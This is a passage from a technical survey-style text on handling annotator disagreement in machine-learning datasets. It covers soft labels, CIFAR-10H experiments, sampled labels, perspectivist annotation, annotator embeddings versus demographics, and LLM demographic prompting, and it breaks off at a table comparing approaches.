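People also disagreed about reasons. Machidon and colleagues measured how far two sets of chosen principles overlap, from 0 for none to 1 for identical sets. In the deontology items, the overlap was nearly the same between two people (0.27) as between a person and a model (0.24). In the commonsense items, the figures were 0.42 and 0.35. The models' general tendency to choose "morally wrong" is therefore better evidence than their failure to match individual people that they judge differently from humans. All five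 annotators had a Central European background, so other groups might give different reasons.

The annotators agreed well on the verdicts themselves, with a kappa of 0.76. Agreement was much lower in Shafiei, Li and Tsvetkov (2026), *Moral Safety in LLMs*, where three annotators read 100 everyday dilemmas. In one, a teacher sees a colleague and close friend bullying students and must decide whether to report it. Kappa for what the person should do was 0.32, and it rose to 0.36 after the annotators had read the likely bad consequences of each option.

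Carelessness or misunderstanding is an unlikely explanation for the disagreement, because the same annotators reached a kappa of 0.92 on which option would benefit the person described, such as the bullying friend. Learning the consequences didn't bring them much closer together, so missing information of that kind was probably not the main cause. They may have weighed loyalty and harm differently, or used different ideas of what makes an action right, but the labels don't show which. Shafiei and colleagues settled the disagreements by majority vote.

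The kappas of 0.76 and 0.32 come from different people doing different tasks, so the gap between them could have several causes. One may be the choice of items, since one set came from a dataset of clear-cut cases and the other from a collection of dilemmas. Each figure depends on which questions the researchers chose to ask, so neither measures how much people agree about morality in general.

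## Soft labels

Shafiei and colleagues settled their annotators' disagreements by majority vote, leaving one verdict for each dilemma. A soft label preserves the disagreement by assigning a probability to every category, and the model trains on those probabilities instead of on a single answer. If three of five annotators call an action wrong and two call it acceptable, the soft label is 0.6 for "wrong" and 0.4 for "acceptable".

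### Where the probabilities come from

The usual method is to divide the number of votes for each category by the number of annotators. The result depends on which annotators are counted. When Ohman and Koufakou made soft labels from the Hemingway annotations, they left out any assistant who had given a sentence no label. If two of three assistants labelled a sentence and one of them chose "fear", then "fear" gets 0.5. Counting the third assistant would make it 0.33. Ohman and Koufakou also tried weighting each vote by how strong the assistant thought the emotion was, from 0 to 10. A weighted label of 0.3 could mean that both assistants rated fear at 3, or that one rated it at 6 and the other saw none.

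Collins, Bhatt and Weller (2022) point out in *Eliciting and Learning with Soft Labels from Every Annotator* that vote counts also miss any doubt the annotators share. Suppose every annotator is 51% sure that a blurred photograph shows a deer and 49% sure that it shows a horse. They all vote for "deer", so "deer" gets a probability of 1. Collins and colleagues instead asked each annotator for probabilities. Annotators gave the most likely category and its probability, could add a second, and ticked any categories that the image definitely did not show.

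An annotator might assign 70% to "truck" and 20% to "automobile", which leaves 10% to distribute. With ten categories, an even spread gives 1.25% to each of the other eight. If the annotator has ruled out six of those, the remaining two get 5% each. The soft label is the average of all the annotators' probabilities.

Soft labels can also come from a fitted rater model such as Dawid and Skene's. In the chest X-ray example, one "yes" from three readers is a vote share of 33% whoever gave it, but the model's estimate depended on which reader it was. The estimate also differs in meaning from a vote share, because the model assumes that every item has one true category. If raters are each right 80% of the time and a category covers half of all items, a 3-to-2 vote gives a probability of 0.8, but a 30-to-20 vote gives more than 0.9999, even though the split is the same. That is reasonable for a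 blurred photograph, but for a moral question it would turn a lasting 60/40 division of opinion into near certainty.

### One item in training

Suppose five annotators judge the earlier case of someone who reads a partner's messages, and three call the action wrong. The votes split as they did on the hateful comment, so the losses are the same: −0.6 ln *p* − 0.4 ln(1 − *p*) for the soft label and −ln *p* for the majority label, where *p* is now the model's probability for "wrong". (With more categories, the soft-label loss is −Σ *qₖ* ln *pₖ*, where *qₖ* is the soft label's probability for category *k* and *pₖ* is the model's.)

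The model computes *p* from a score equal to ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)). Training pushes this score up or down with a strength equal to the target minus *p*, which is 1 − *p* for the majority label and 0.6 − *p* for the soft label.

| Model's probability of "wrong" | Loss, majority label | Push on the score | Loss, soft label | Push on the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.69 | +0.5 | 0.69 | +0.1 |
| 0.6 | 0.51 | +0.4 | 0.67 | 0 |
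| 0.7 | 0.36 | +0.3 | 0.70 | −0.1 |
| 0.9 | 0.11 | +0.1 | 0.98 | −0.3 |

Above 60%, the majority label pushes the score up and the soft label pushes it down. If the model starts at 50% and each step changes the score by exactly the push, 100 steps with the majority label take the model to 99%, and 100 steps with the soft label take it to 60%. The soft-label loss cannot fall below 0.67 on this item, so a high training loss doesn't necessarily mean training has failed.

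### How little five votes reveal

The soft label of 0.6 is a rough estimate, based on five votes, of how a larger population would vote. Its standard error is √(*q*(1 − *q*)/*n*) = √(0.6 × 0.4/5) = 0.22. A 95% confidence interval runs from about 23% to 88%, so the split is compatible with a large majority on either side. With 25 annotators the standard error would be 0.10, and with 100 it would be 0.05.

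Unanimous votes are just as uncertain, though they look safer. If a fifth of the population would disagree with the majority about an item, a random panel of five will still be unanimous 33% of the time, and a panel of three 52% of the time.

Some of this error cancels out in training. If different people label each item, some soft labels will be too high and others too low, and a model that treats similar items alike will learn something close to their average. The errors do not cancel if the same few people label everything, because the model learns their labelling habits. A model flexible enough to memorise individual items can also learn the chance errors in each item's label.

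Smoothing makes soft labels from small panels less extreme. One simple method adds an imaginary vote to each category, so a 3-to-2 vote becomes 4/7 = 0.57 and a 5-to-0 vote becomes 6/7 = 0.86. With 100 real votes, the imaginary ones would have little effect. Another common method puts the raw counts through the softmax function, which raises *e* to the power of each count and divides by the total. This gives 0.73 for a 3-to-2 vote but more than 0.999 for a 30-to-20 vote, so it is a poor choice for large panels. "Label smoothing" does not use the vote counts. It takes a fixed amount of probability from the hard label and spreads it over the categories, whether the item is disputed or clear.

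Pooling adjusts an item's label using the votes on similar items. If three of five annotators label a comment "hateful" and similar comments average 80% "hateful", a developer might count that average as five extra votes, four of them "hateful". This changes the comment's label from 0.6 to (3 + 4)/10 = 0.7. Pooling helps if the comments really are alike, but if the others are sincere insults and this one is a joke that uses the same slur, it moves the label in the wrong direction.

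### CIFAR-10H

The best-known evidence for soft labels comes from a study that avoided the small-sample problem by collecting many votes on each image. In *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust* (2019), Peterson, Battleday and colleagues took 10,000 tiny photographs from CIFAR-10, a standard image collection with ten categories such as "cat", "frog" and "truck", and had 2,571 people each sort 200 of them. The resulting dataset, CIFAR-10H, has 511,400 judgments, or about 51 per image.

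The researchers trained eight kinds of neural network on either CIFAR-10's official hard labels or the share of annotators' votes for each category, then tested them on other images, scoring them against official labels. The hardest test set contained animals and objects only loosely related to the CIFAR-10 categories, with zebras counted as horses and ibexes as deer.

| Test images | Accuracy, hard labels | Accuracy, soft labels | Loss, hard labels | Loss, soft labels |
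|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other CIFAR-10 images | 83.5% | 84.5% | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Loosely related images | 49.4% | 51.4% | 2.9 | 1.8 |

Training on soft labels improved accuracy only slightly. It reduced the loss more, mainly because the networks were much less confident when they were wrong and only slightly less confident when they were right.

Peterson and colleagues also tested an extreme form of pooling, giving every image in a category that category's average soft label. For one network, the loss against people's votes on new images was 0.54 after training on hard labels, 0.42 with the pooled labels and 0.34 with each image's own soft label. Most of the improvement therefore came from information about which categories people tend to confuse, such as cats and dogs, and the rest came from the votes on individual images.

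This is good evidence that a split vote carries information, but the disagreement was of an easy kind, because nobody disputed what the categories meant, such as what a frog is. Uma and colleagues note that people disagreed about these images because they were small and hard to make out, and that each still showed an object with only one correct label.

### Asking annotators how sure they are

Collins and colleagues wanted to get similar results from fewer people. They recruited 248 participants and collected about six sets of probabilities for each of 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, most of which the earlier annotators had disagreed on. They then trained networks on 900 of these images and 6,100 others with hard labels.

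Training on only hard labels gave a loss of 2.03, measured against the CIFAR-10H votes on other images. Training on the six annotators' probabilities gave 1.37, and training on the votes of about 51 annotators gave 1.33. The difference between the last two is well within the margin of error, so six people who state their confidence can replace roughly 50 who only vote.

They did not save time, however, because each set of probabilities took a median of 32 seconds, compared with 1.8 seconds for a vote. Six annotators therefore spent 192 seconds on an image, while 51 voters spent about 92. The method makes more sense where annotators are scarce, as with medical specialists. But one person's "50%" may not mean the same as another's. The instructions also asked participants to consider how 100 other workers would respond, which mixes a person's own doubt with a guess about other people.

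Two of the paper's comparisons suggest that the exact probabilities matter less than one might expect. In a version of the training that used one annotator's answer at a time, ignoring the stated probabilities and giving equal weight to each annotator's two most likely categories produced a loss of 1.30, compared with 1.28 for the full method, a difference again within the margin of error. Labels that gave all ten categories the same probability, and so contained no information about what an image shows, still reduced the loss from 2.03 to 1.60. More than half of the benefit came from making the networks less sure about difficult images, though people's votes were needed to identify those images.

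### Soft labels against sampled hard labels

A developer can also keep the split by varying an item's hard label from one pass through the data to the next. The item about the partner's messages would have the label "wrong" in about 60% of passes and "acceptable" in the rest. If the model's probability for "wrong" is 0.7, a "wrong" label pushes the score up by 0.3 and an "acceptable" label pushes it down by 0.7. The average push is 0.6 × 0.3 − 0.4 × 0.7 = −0.1, the same as with the soft label.

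Gheibi and Ghazizadeh (2026), in *Same Target, Different Basins*, prove that this holds in general, so the two methods differ only in how much the pushes vary from one pass to the next. They compared the methods by training the same type of network with each on 8,000 CIFAR-10H images and testing it on the other 2,000. The table gives averages over ten runs, with the loss measured against people's votes.

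| Training labels | Loss | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Majority label | 0.73 | 85.7% |
| Label smoothing | 0.63 | 85.9% |
| Soft label | 0.51 | 86.9% |
| Hard label, sampled anew on each pass | 0.51 | 87.0% |

Soft labels and sampled labels did equally well, and both clearly beat the majority label on the loss. Sampled labels are also hard, so the majority label does worse because it always leaves out the minority's answer, not because it is hard. The votes also have to be matched to the right images. When Gheibi and Ghazizadeh shuffled the votes among the images, accuracy fell to 12%, close to the 10% expected from guessing. Label smoothing, which ignores how the votes were split, achieved nearly half of the improvement in the loss. This fits the finding of Collins and colleagues that part of the benefit is just lower confidence.

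With fewer votes, sampled labels seemed to do slightly better. The researchers simulated panels of 5, 10, 25 and 50 annotators by drawing votes at random from the full set. At five votes, the loss was 0.59 for soft labels and 0.56 for sampled ones. All three ways of delivering hard labels did better than soft labels at every panel size. But each result rests on only five runs, and none was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The soft-label loss also rose from 0.54 with 25 votes to 0.56 with 50, when extra votes should have lowered it, so chance can produce differences about as large as the advantage of sampling.

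Sampling has to continue throughout training. A single vote chosen at random is a fair sample of opinion, but a network trained on it enough times will learn it as the answer. When the researchers kept each sampled label for 50 passes before drawing again, the loss rose from 0.50 to 0.67, most of the way to the majority-label result.

### Soft labels for a disputed judgment

Whether a comment is sexist is a better test for contested categories than whether a photograph shows a frog. For *What Majority Labels Hide*, Bazaid and Zubiaga (2026) collected 6,731 YouTube comments in Saudi, Egyptian and Moroccan Arabic. Three native speakers of each dialect labelled every comment in that dialect, so the soft label for "sexist" could only be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1. The annotators disagreed on 34% of the comments. Carelessness probably explains little of this disagreement, because they gave the same label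 both times to 93% of the comments they saw twice.

The researchers trained two Arabic language models on majority labels and on soft labels. They measured how well each predicted the majority label with Macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for "sexist" and "not sexist". Macro-F1 averaged 0.751 across the three dialects with either kind of label, and no individual difference was statistically significant.

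They also measured the distance between the model's probability and the annotators' votes, on a scale from 0 to 2. Soft labels reduced the average distance only from 0.51 to 0.49, but this average combines two opposite effects. Two models were each tested on the three dialects separately and on all of them together, giving eight comparisons. Soft labels brought the predictions closer to the votes on disputed comments in seven comparisons, but moved them further from the votes on unanimous comments in six.

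Both effects would follow if the soft-label models had simply become less confident in all their predictions. For example, a model might lower its probability of "sexist" from 0.95 to 0.80 for two comments. The gap between prediction and votes would shrink from 0.28 to 0.13 for a comment that two of three annotators called sexist, but grow from 0.05 to 0.20 for one that all three called sexist.

The soft-label models showed little sign of having learned to lower their confidence only on comments that divide people. When Bazaid and Zubiaga used the models' uncertainty to rank comments by how likely they were to split the annotators, the best AUROC was 0.66, compared with 0.60 for a simple model based on word counts. On the Egyptian comments, one soft-label model predicted a split vote for 56% of comments, when the true figure was 25%. A website could not rely on these models to find disputed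 comments to send to human moderators.

Inoshita and Ueno found that three standard methods matched the raters' votes in GoEmotions slightly less closely when trained on soft labels than when trained on majority labels. The divergence was about 0.53 with soft labels and 0.52 with majority labels, where 0 is a perfect match. This may be because each soft label is a very rough estimate, based on only three to five raters and covering 28 categories. Inoshita and Ueno also trained only the final layer of a language model, and training the whole model might have made soft labels more useful.

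These results agree with what Uma and colleagues had found across several language and image datasets. Training on soft labels alone worked best on large datasets with many judgments per item from good annotators. On other datasets, the most accurate models generally learned from both expert labels and soft labels. They did not test subjective tasks such as judging sexism, so the case for soft labels is stronger for large panels and unclear items than for small panels and disputed categories.

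### What a soft label leaves out

A soft label records how one group of people voted. Among the Moroccan annotators, one called 33% of the comments sexist and another called 55% sexist. All the annotators did well on clear test items, so they probably had different thresholds for calling a comment sexist. A soft label of 1/3 does not record whether the one "sexist" vote came from the strictest annotator or the most lenient. Three other Moroccan annotators might have given the same comment a label of 0 or 2/3.

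A soft label also doesn't record why people disagreed. The joke with a slur and the unclear insult both get a soft label of 0.5, although only the disagreement about the joke comes from annotators following different rules. Asking annotators for probabilities could help. Half of them might say 90% for the joke and the other half 10%, while everyone might say 50% for the unclear insult. Averaging the answers, as Collins and colleagues did, removes this difference, so a project that collects probabilities should keep each person's separately.

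Soft labels help least when annotators share a definition that others dispute. Suppose five clinicians assess a patient with four severe symptoms from the depression checklist. If they all correctly apply the rule requiring five symptoms, the soft label for "major depression" is 0. A hundred clinicians would produce the same label and make it look even more reliable, although little evidence supports the threshold. One of the Egyptian comments told a woman that the hijab is an obligation for Muslim women and not a choice. All three annotators labelled it "not sexist", while the language model GPT-5.6 Terra, given the same written definition, labelled it "sexist". The annotators may well be right, but their soft label of 0 doesn't show that anyone could read the definition differently. Missing options can also hide disagreement. Ohman and Koufakou had to drop "determination" and other emotions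 that the assistants had written in, and they note that this can make the assistants seem to agree more than they did.

A majority label would be just as wrong as a soft label about the patient with four symptoms, and it would also hide the dispute over the joke. Anyone can work out the majority label from a soft label made from votes, but not the reverse. The main arguments for majority voting are practical. It can be more robust when a developer's assumptions about annotators' errors are wrong, as Cheng and colleagues found, and users are less likely to misread the result. If three of five clinicians diagnose depression, the patient's soft label is 0.6, which a user could easily mistake for a 60% chance that the patient is ill. Publishing the counts with the soft labels would make this mistake less likely and show whether 0.6 stands for three votes out of five or 60 out of 100.

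## Perspectivist annotation

A perspectivist project stores each annotator's labels separately and uses them in training and evaluation. A model can then learn that one annotator calls every slur hateful while another looks for an intention to demean. Soft labels lose this information because they record how many annotators chose each category, but not which ones.

### Weak and strong perspectivism

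*Toward a Perspectivist Turn in Ground Truthing for Predictive Computing* (Cabitza, Campagner and Basile, 2023) distinguishes weak from strong perspectivism. In weak perspectivism, researchers collect many opinions about each item and then reduce them to a single label by vote or expert discussion. In strong perspectivism, they keep all the labels when they train or test the model. Weak perspectivism is close to ordinary practice, so most of the controversy is about the strong form.

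The boundary between weak and strong methods is blurry. In an earlier version of the paper, under the same title, Basile, Cabitza and colleagues (2021) describe copying each item once for every label it received. In the text they call this the easiest strong method, but in a table they list it as weak. In that table they also list soft labels as strong, although soft labels don't preserve the annotators' identities.

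One reason to keep every label is that a majority label can misrepresent the judgments of almost everyone who contributed to it. Cabitza and colleagues describe a study in which 13 radiologists diagnosed 427 images, and none of them agreed with the majority on more than 89% of the images. In a study of emotion recognition, raters matched the majority less than half the time on average.

The other reason is to protect minority views. If a fifth of a population holds a view, and developers take majority votes from random panels of five, that view will win in only 6% of panels. This aim can conflict with accuracy, because an accurate record of opinion also includes prejudiced opinions. A minority label can also be a mistake, as when one radiologist overlooks a tumour that the others see, and protecting it does not help patients.

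### What a soft label loses when two groups disagree

Suppose half the annotators on a project think partners are entitled to privacy, and the other half think partners should keep nothing from each other. Both groups judge two actions, and the table gives the chance that a member of each group will call each action wrong.

| Action | Privacy group | Openness group | Soft label for "wrong" |
|---|---|---|---|
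| Reading a partner's messages | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Hiding a bank account from a partner | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.5 |

A model trained on the soft labels will give 0.5 for both actions, as it would if every annotator had chosen labels by tossing a coin.

The individual labels contain much more information than the soft labels. Someone who says reading the messages is wrong has a 90% chance of belonging to the privacy group. The chance that they will also say the hidden account is wrong is therefore 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18, whereas the soft labels alone would give an estimate of 0.5. Individual labels also let a developer adjust for a different population, such as a website where 80% of users belong to the privacy group. This isn't possible with the soft labels alone, because they don't show which votes came from the same people.

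Demographic information may be a poor substitute for a person's earlier labels. Suppose 60% of women and 40% of men belong to the privacy group. A model given only the fact that an annotator is a woman should assign a probability of 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.58 to her calling it wrong to read the messages. Given only the fact that the annotator called a similar breach of privacy wrong, it should assign 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. Gender would be the better guide only if it lined up closely with the two groups. For example, if all the women valued privacy and all the men valued openness, the probability for a woman would be 0.9 based on gender alone.

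### How a model represents individual annotators

Xu and Jurgens (2026), in *Beyond Consensus*, survey more than 110 papers on learning from disagreement. Many of the models in them begin with an encoder, a network that turns a text *x* into a list of numbers *h*. In one common design, all annotators share the encoder but each has a separate output. Annotator *j*'s output computes a probability from *h* with its own set of weights, *wⱼ*:

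pⱼ = σ(wⱼ · h),

where σ converts any score into a number between 0 and 1. If only annotators 7 and 12 labelled a comment, training compares outputs 7 and 12 with their labels and ignores the rest. The encoder learns from everybody's labels, while each output learns from one person's. Averaging the outputs gives a predicted label distribution.

This design needs many labels from each person. If *h* contains several hundred numbers, the model must learn several hundred weights for each person's output, but many crowd workers label only about 20 items.

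Annotator embeddings need less data per person. An embedding is a short list of numbers, *eⱼ*, that represents annotator *j*. A single output, shared by everyone, combines *h* with *eⱼ* to predict that person's label. The embeddings are learned with the rest of the model, so people who label alike tend to get similar embeddings. Labels from one member of the privacy group can then improve predictions for another. But a new annotator has no embedding until they have labelled something.

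Developers can give a model demographic information about each annotator, such as age, gender, race or education, alone or with an embedding. The model can then predict how someone who has never labelled anything would label an item. The accuracy of these predictions depends on how closely opinions follow those attributes.

A language model can also imitate an annotator without further training. A developer might show it ten comments with one person's labels and ask how that person would label an eleventh. *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (2026) compares prompts containing such examples, a written profile of the annotator's habits, or both. It also tests a prompt containing only the annotator's ID, which shows the model's default behaviour because the prompt includes nothing about how that person labels. In a related test, a classifier identified annotators far more accurately from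 several of their annotations than from one, so a prompt with a single example is unlikely to capture much about an annotator.

### Individual history against demographics

In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) provide the best evidence that a person's history matters more than their demographics. They combined five datasets in which 2,614 American annotators had rated 21,632 texts for qualities such as offensiveness, politeness and intimacy. They trained a language model to predict each person's ratings from the text alone, or from the text with the annotator's demographics, ID number, or both, and repeated each experiment 30 times.

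Annotators' demographics improved the predictions slightly, and their ID numbers improved them much more. Adding demographics to the ID numbers made no substantial difference. ID numbers also brought the predicted distribution of ratings closer to the real one on texts the annotators disagreed about. But for annotators whose ratings were not in the training data, neither ID numbers nor demographics gave a meaningful advantage over the text alone.

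Demographics did not improve the model's predictions for new annotators, as they should have if it had learned how demographics relate to opinions. Orlikowski and colleagues suspected that the model was instead using them to identify individual annotators. In the intimacy data, 16 annotators were white women aged 18 to 24 with a college degree, but only one was an Asian woman aged 35 to 39 with a graduate degree. Demographics helped mainly with annotators whose combination was unique, and hardly at all with those who shared a common one. People with rare combinations might also have had experiences that affect their opinions more strongly, but the failure on new annotators favours the explanation that the model was identifying individuals. The main experiments used one small model from 2024, though a limited test with a second model gave the same pattern.

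Zhang and Çöltekin (2026), in *Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations*, argue instead that demographics help when a model has many attributes to combine and each annotator has given few labels. Their model gives similar demographic representations to annotators who label alike, and it had the best F1 score for predicting individual labels. The table shows their hate-speech results with three text encoders.

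| Model | Sentence-BERT | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text only, trained on majority labels | 0.415 | 0.698 | 0.702 |
| One output per annotator | 0.608 | – | – |
| Text and demographics | 0.725 | 0.708 | 0.710 |

The demographic model beats the text-only model by 0.31 with the first encoder, but by only 0.01 with the other two, so most of the large gap came from the text-only model working badly with one encoder. The best demographic result is about 0.02 higher than the best text-only result, which is roughly the variation between training runs. For toxic comments, the difference between the best results is 0.03.

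The experiment also doesn't rule out the name-tag explanation, in which a combination of attributes identifies an individual annotator. Zhang and Çöltekin kept the test texts separate from the training texts, but nearly all the people who labelled the hate-speech test texts had also labelled training texts. With so many attributes, many of these annotators probably had a unique combination. A test on new annotators would help decide between the two explanations.

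Demographics may still be useful with better data. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) reports good results from a demographic model when each item has many labels and the annotators are diverse. Asking annotators more specific questions may also help. In *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift*, Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues (2024) cite a study in which annotators' social media use and their views on whether toxic content was a problem greatly helped to predict their hate-speech labels.

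Muscato, Passaro and colleagues (2025), in *Perspectives in Play*, report larger gains from a simpler method. Their "multi-perspective" models learn from soft labels, without annotators' identities. On a hate-speech dataset, one such model had a Macro-F1 of 72%, compared with 49% for a model trained on majority labels and 48% for an ensemble of models that each learned from one annotator. But the ensemble's scores, 91.5% accuracy and 47.8% Macro-F1, are exactly what a model would get by labeling every post "not hateful", and the majority-label model did barely better. The multi-perspective model improved mainly by detecting some hate speech where the others had detected almost none. Better training on majority labels might have done the same. On a dataset of abusive conversations, the majority-label model scored higher, 61% to 49%.

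### Recording opinions or enforcing a definition

Whether a project should keep annotators' individual opinions depends on its purpose. In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (2021), Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues distinguish descriptive annotation, in which annotators give their own opinions, from prescriptive annotation, in which they apply one definition set out in guidelines. The team randomly divided 60 people into three equal groups and had every group label the same 200 tweets as hateful or not.

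| Question and instructions | Average agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the annotator personally feels the post is hateful | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Whether the post meets the criteria for hate speech, with a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| Whether the post meets the criteria for hate speech, with detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

The short definition produced no more agreement than asking for personal opinions, so researchers who give annotators a one-sentence definition may be collecting opinions without realising it. The detailed guidelines produced much more agreement, but the kappa of 0.78 shows only that people could follow them. The psychologists who diagnosed the solar temperament agreed perfectly, so agreement alone does not establish that a category is valid.

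A company that has to apply a published content policy needs prescriptive labels. If two annotators disagree, one has misapplied the guidelines or the guidelines are unclear, and the company can correct either. A researcher who wants to know what different people find hateful needs descriptive labels, from enough people to represent the population. That can take dozens or hundreds of annotators per item. Röttger and colleagues cite a study with 641 annotators that covered only 15 texts. They warn against vague instructions that lead to neither a good survey of opinion nor a consistent policy.

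Developers can't safely use factual labels in place of judgments about whether a rule was broken, or the reverse. Fleisig and colleagues describe an experiment in which people judged either whether clothes had certain features or whether the clothes broke a dress code that banned those features. People were less likely to report a violation than the features. A model trained on the factual labels would therefore be stricter than people judging violations.

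Many projects need to combine fixed rules with annotator judgment. An annotator might reasonably label a painting of a bird "painting" or "bird", but not "cat", so the guidelines rule out "cat" and let the annotator choose between the other two. For hate speech, people disagree about which labels are reasonable, and Fleisig and colleagues ask researchers to state openly which ones they allow.

### Stereotypes in place of perspectives

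A developer might tell a language model to answer as a member of a group instead of recruiting annotators from that group. To test whether this works, Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, prompted 23 models with and without a demographic profile. They compared the models' ratings of offensiveness, politeness and intimacy with those of real annotators. Their similarity score is 1 if the two distributions of ratings match exactly and 0 if they lie at opposite ends of the scale.

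For instruction-tuned models, which have had extra training to follow requests, profiles had almost no effect on average, but they slightly improved the match with White annotators and with men, and worsened it for Black and Asian annotators and for women. On offensiveness, a Black profile lowered the match with real Black annotators by 0.074, as if 30% of the ratings had moved one step further away on the five-point scale. With a Black woman's profile, the match fell by 0.087.

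The models seem to have exaggerated some differences between groups and introduced others. On a scale from 0 to 1, Black annotators rated the texts 0.052 more offensive than annotators did on average, but a Black profile raised the instruction-tuned models' ratings by 0.080. Women's ratings were almost the same as the average, yet a female profile raised the models' ratings by 0.039. Asian annotators rated emails as less polite than average, but an Asian profile made the models rate them as more polite. Adding more attributes to a prompt doesn't reliably help, and *Demographic Prompting at Scale* (2026) found that it can reduce agreement with people.

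This is strong evidence against replacing real annotators with invented ones, at least for offensiveness, but weaker evidence against perspectivism, which was meant to preserve what real people said. In the same experiment, profiles made base models, which have had no instruction training, match every group more closely, though they started with a poorer match. A model trained on individual histories also needs group stereotypes less, but it can represent only people who have labelled something.

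### Mistakes preserved as views

A model of an individual annotator learns that person's mistakes along with their opinions. If an annotator has misread the instructions and labels sarcastic praise as sincere, a perfect model of that annotator will do the same, and a perspectivist evaluation will count its answers as correct. Basile and colleagues list separating subjectivity from error as an open problem, and say researchers still need to work out when it is possible.

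Inconsistency also limits how accurately any such model can predict an annotator's labels. Xu and Jurgens cite a study of four language tasks in which annotators gave inconsistent answers about 25% of the time, compared with 7% in the Arabic sexism study. Suppose an annotator gives their usual answer with probability *p* for every item in a two-category task. Two answers to the same item then match with probability *p*² + (1 − *p*)². If they match 75% of the time, *p* is about 0.85, so even a perfect model of the annotator would match only about 85% of their labels.

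Fleisig and colleagues recommend checking annotators without removing those who disagree with the rest. Researchers can ask the same question twice, hold qualifying rounds, or include control items on which no reasonable person would disagree. These checks catch spam and carelessness but miss consistent misunderstandings, and control items require somebody to decide which views are unreasonable. The checks reduce errors, but a dataset that keeps every label will probably still contain some.

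### Sincerity, truth and working conditions

Valette (2024), in *What Does Perspectivism Mean?*, argues that perspectivists mistake sincerity for truth, since a label can sincerely express what an annotator thinks without being true of the text. If researchers want to study annotators' sincere reactions, Valette asks why they record age and origin but not whether annotators were tired, hungry or worried when labelling.

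The complaint about truth is fair against Aroyo and Welty, who presented their method as a new theory of truth, but it is less fair against perspectivism in general. A pollster can record what voters believe about the economy without holding that all those beliefs are true. Pérez Navarro (2022) argues in *Equal Validity or Nonneutrality?* that even relativists need not treat all views as equally valid. The complaint is also fair when developers use sincere labels as ground truth for something other than opinion, such as whether a patient is ill.

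Valette also objects that perspectivism leaves annotation as tedious, badly paid piecework, sometimes with repeated exposure to hateful content. Keeping each worker's opinion does not improve the job, and some of the variation that perspectivists value may come from exhaustion. This criticism seems right, though it applies equally to projects that take a majority vote.

As an alternative, Valette wants researchers to spend more effort on choosing and understanding texts and less on collecting quick labels. They could use texts that come with labels, such as reviews with star ratings, or gather everything written by someone known for hateful posts. Star ratings work well because reviewers are the best authority on their own opinions. Selecting texts by author only shifts the dispute from posts to people, because someone still has to decide who counts as habitually hateful. Those writers may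 also write harmless posts.

### Whose perspective should decide

A model can predict how different groups will judge an action, but a website still has to decide whether to delete a comment or leave it up. *Jury Learning*, a 2022 system by Gordon and colleagues, has the developer explicitly choose whose judgments count by specifying the make-up of a jury. The model then predicts how the jury's members would vote. A jury drawn only from the privacy group would condemn reading a partner's messages, while one drawn from the openness group would accept it, and the system does not determine which jury is right.

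Fleisig and colleagues describe a range of answers to whose opinions should count, from "democratic" to "expert-driven". When a community sets its own norms, every member's opinion matters, but it would be unreasonable to let people without medical training label medical records. They also count lived experience as expertise, since members of a group may recognise an insult that others miss. This is a good reason to recruit group members as annotators, but it doesn't settle how much weight their labels should have. They may disagree with each other, and deleting a comment also affects the person who wrote it.

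Giving every user a personal model avoids some of these conflicts, because one reader can hide comments that another sees. But Fleisig and colleagues point out that personalisation can also reinforce misinformation a user already believes, so someone has to decide where to allow it. Personalisation also doesn't help when one decision applies to everybody.

Xu and Jurgens found that most fairness evaluations report how well a model predicts each group's labels without specifying what result would be fair. Even if a model predicted every group's labels equally well, a website using it would still have to decide which group's predicted label to act on.

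Protecting minority views can also burden the people who hold them. A project may ask a few people to do much of the labelling and to disclose personal details. They may also lose their anonymity, because a combination of attributes that lets a model identify an annotator, as in the name-tag result, might also let a reader of the dataset do so.

### When experts follow rival theories

Experts often disagree even on questions that look factual. Basile and colleagues cite a kappa of 0.25 for grading ovarian cancer slides. Cabitza and colleagues describe a study in which clinicians identifying Parkinson's disease disagreed on more than half the cases, and group discussion did not fully resolve the disagreement. For such tasks, Basile and colleagues suggest giving more weight to the most reliable experts, but measuring reliability by agreement would again count labels based on a minority theory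 as errors.

Suppose 80 of 100 clinicians use the DSM checklist for depression. The other 20 diagnose it only when the symptoms keep one another going, as the network approach would suggest. For one patient, a perspectivist model predicts that 90% of the first group and 10% of the second would diagnose depression, or 74% overall. The 74% predicts what a second opinion is likely to be, not whether the patient is ill. If a lecture persuaded ten clinicians to switch from the checklist to the network approach, the figure would change with no new evidence about depression.

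The rival theories are partly hypotheses, so research can provide evidence against them. For example, researchers could follow the patients on whom the two rules disagree. If these patients responded to treatment no better than people whom both rules classify as healthy, that would count against the checklist as a guide to treatment. Strong perspectivism helps researchers identify which patients to follow by keeping the rules' labels separate, but the labels cannot show how those patients would respond to treatment.

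Experts also differ over choices that need not be true or false. A suicide-prevention service might accept a diagnosis of depression at four symptoms to miss fewer people, while a drug trial might require six so that its patients are clearly ill. The two teams could still agree on every fact about depression. Both sets of labels are worth keeping if users know the purpose of each. Disputes about what counts as evidence fall between factual disagreements and choices like these. For example, treatment results alone might not settle whether a diagnosis needs a known biological basis.

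Modelling each clinician separately would not distinguish these cases, because an individual's labels combine a theory, a personal threshold and some mistakes. Recording the reason for each label would help more, and *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) proposes that annotators record which guideline they relied on for each item. Most projects do not keep this information, so nobody can later check whether two clinicians who disagreed were applying the same rule.

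## Representing doubt about the category itself

Keeping each annotator's labels preserves rival definitions of a category only if the annotators hold those definitions. Developers can instead choose the definitions and label every item under each one. They can also train the model to predict another target, such as a symptom score or a later relapse, or let it withhold an answer.

| Approach | What developers collect | What the model outputs | Main cost | Dispute it helps with |
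|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several definitions | A label under each definition | A probability for each definition | More labelling | Where the boundary lies |
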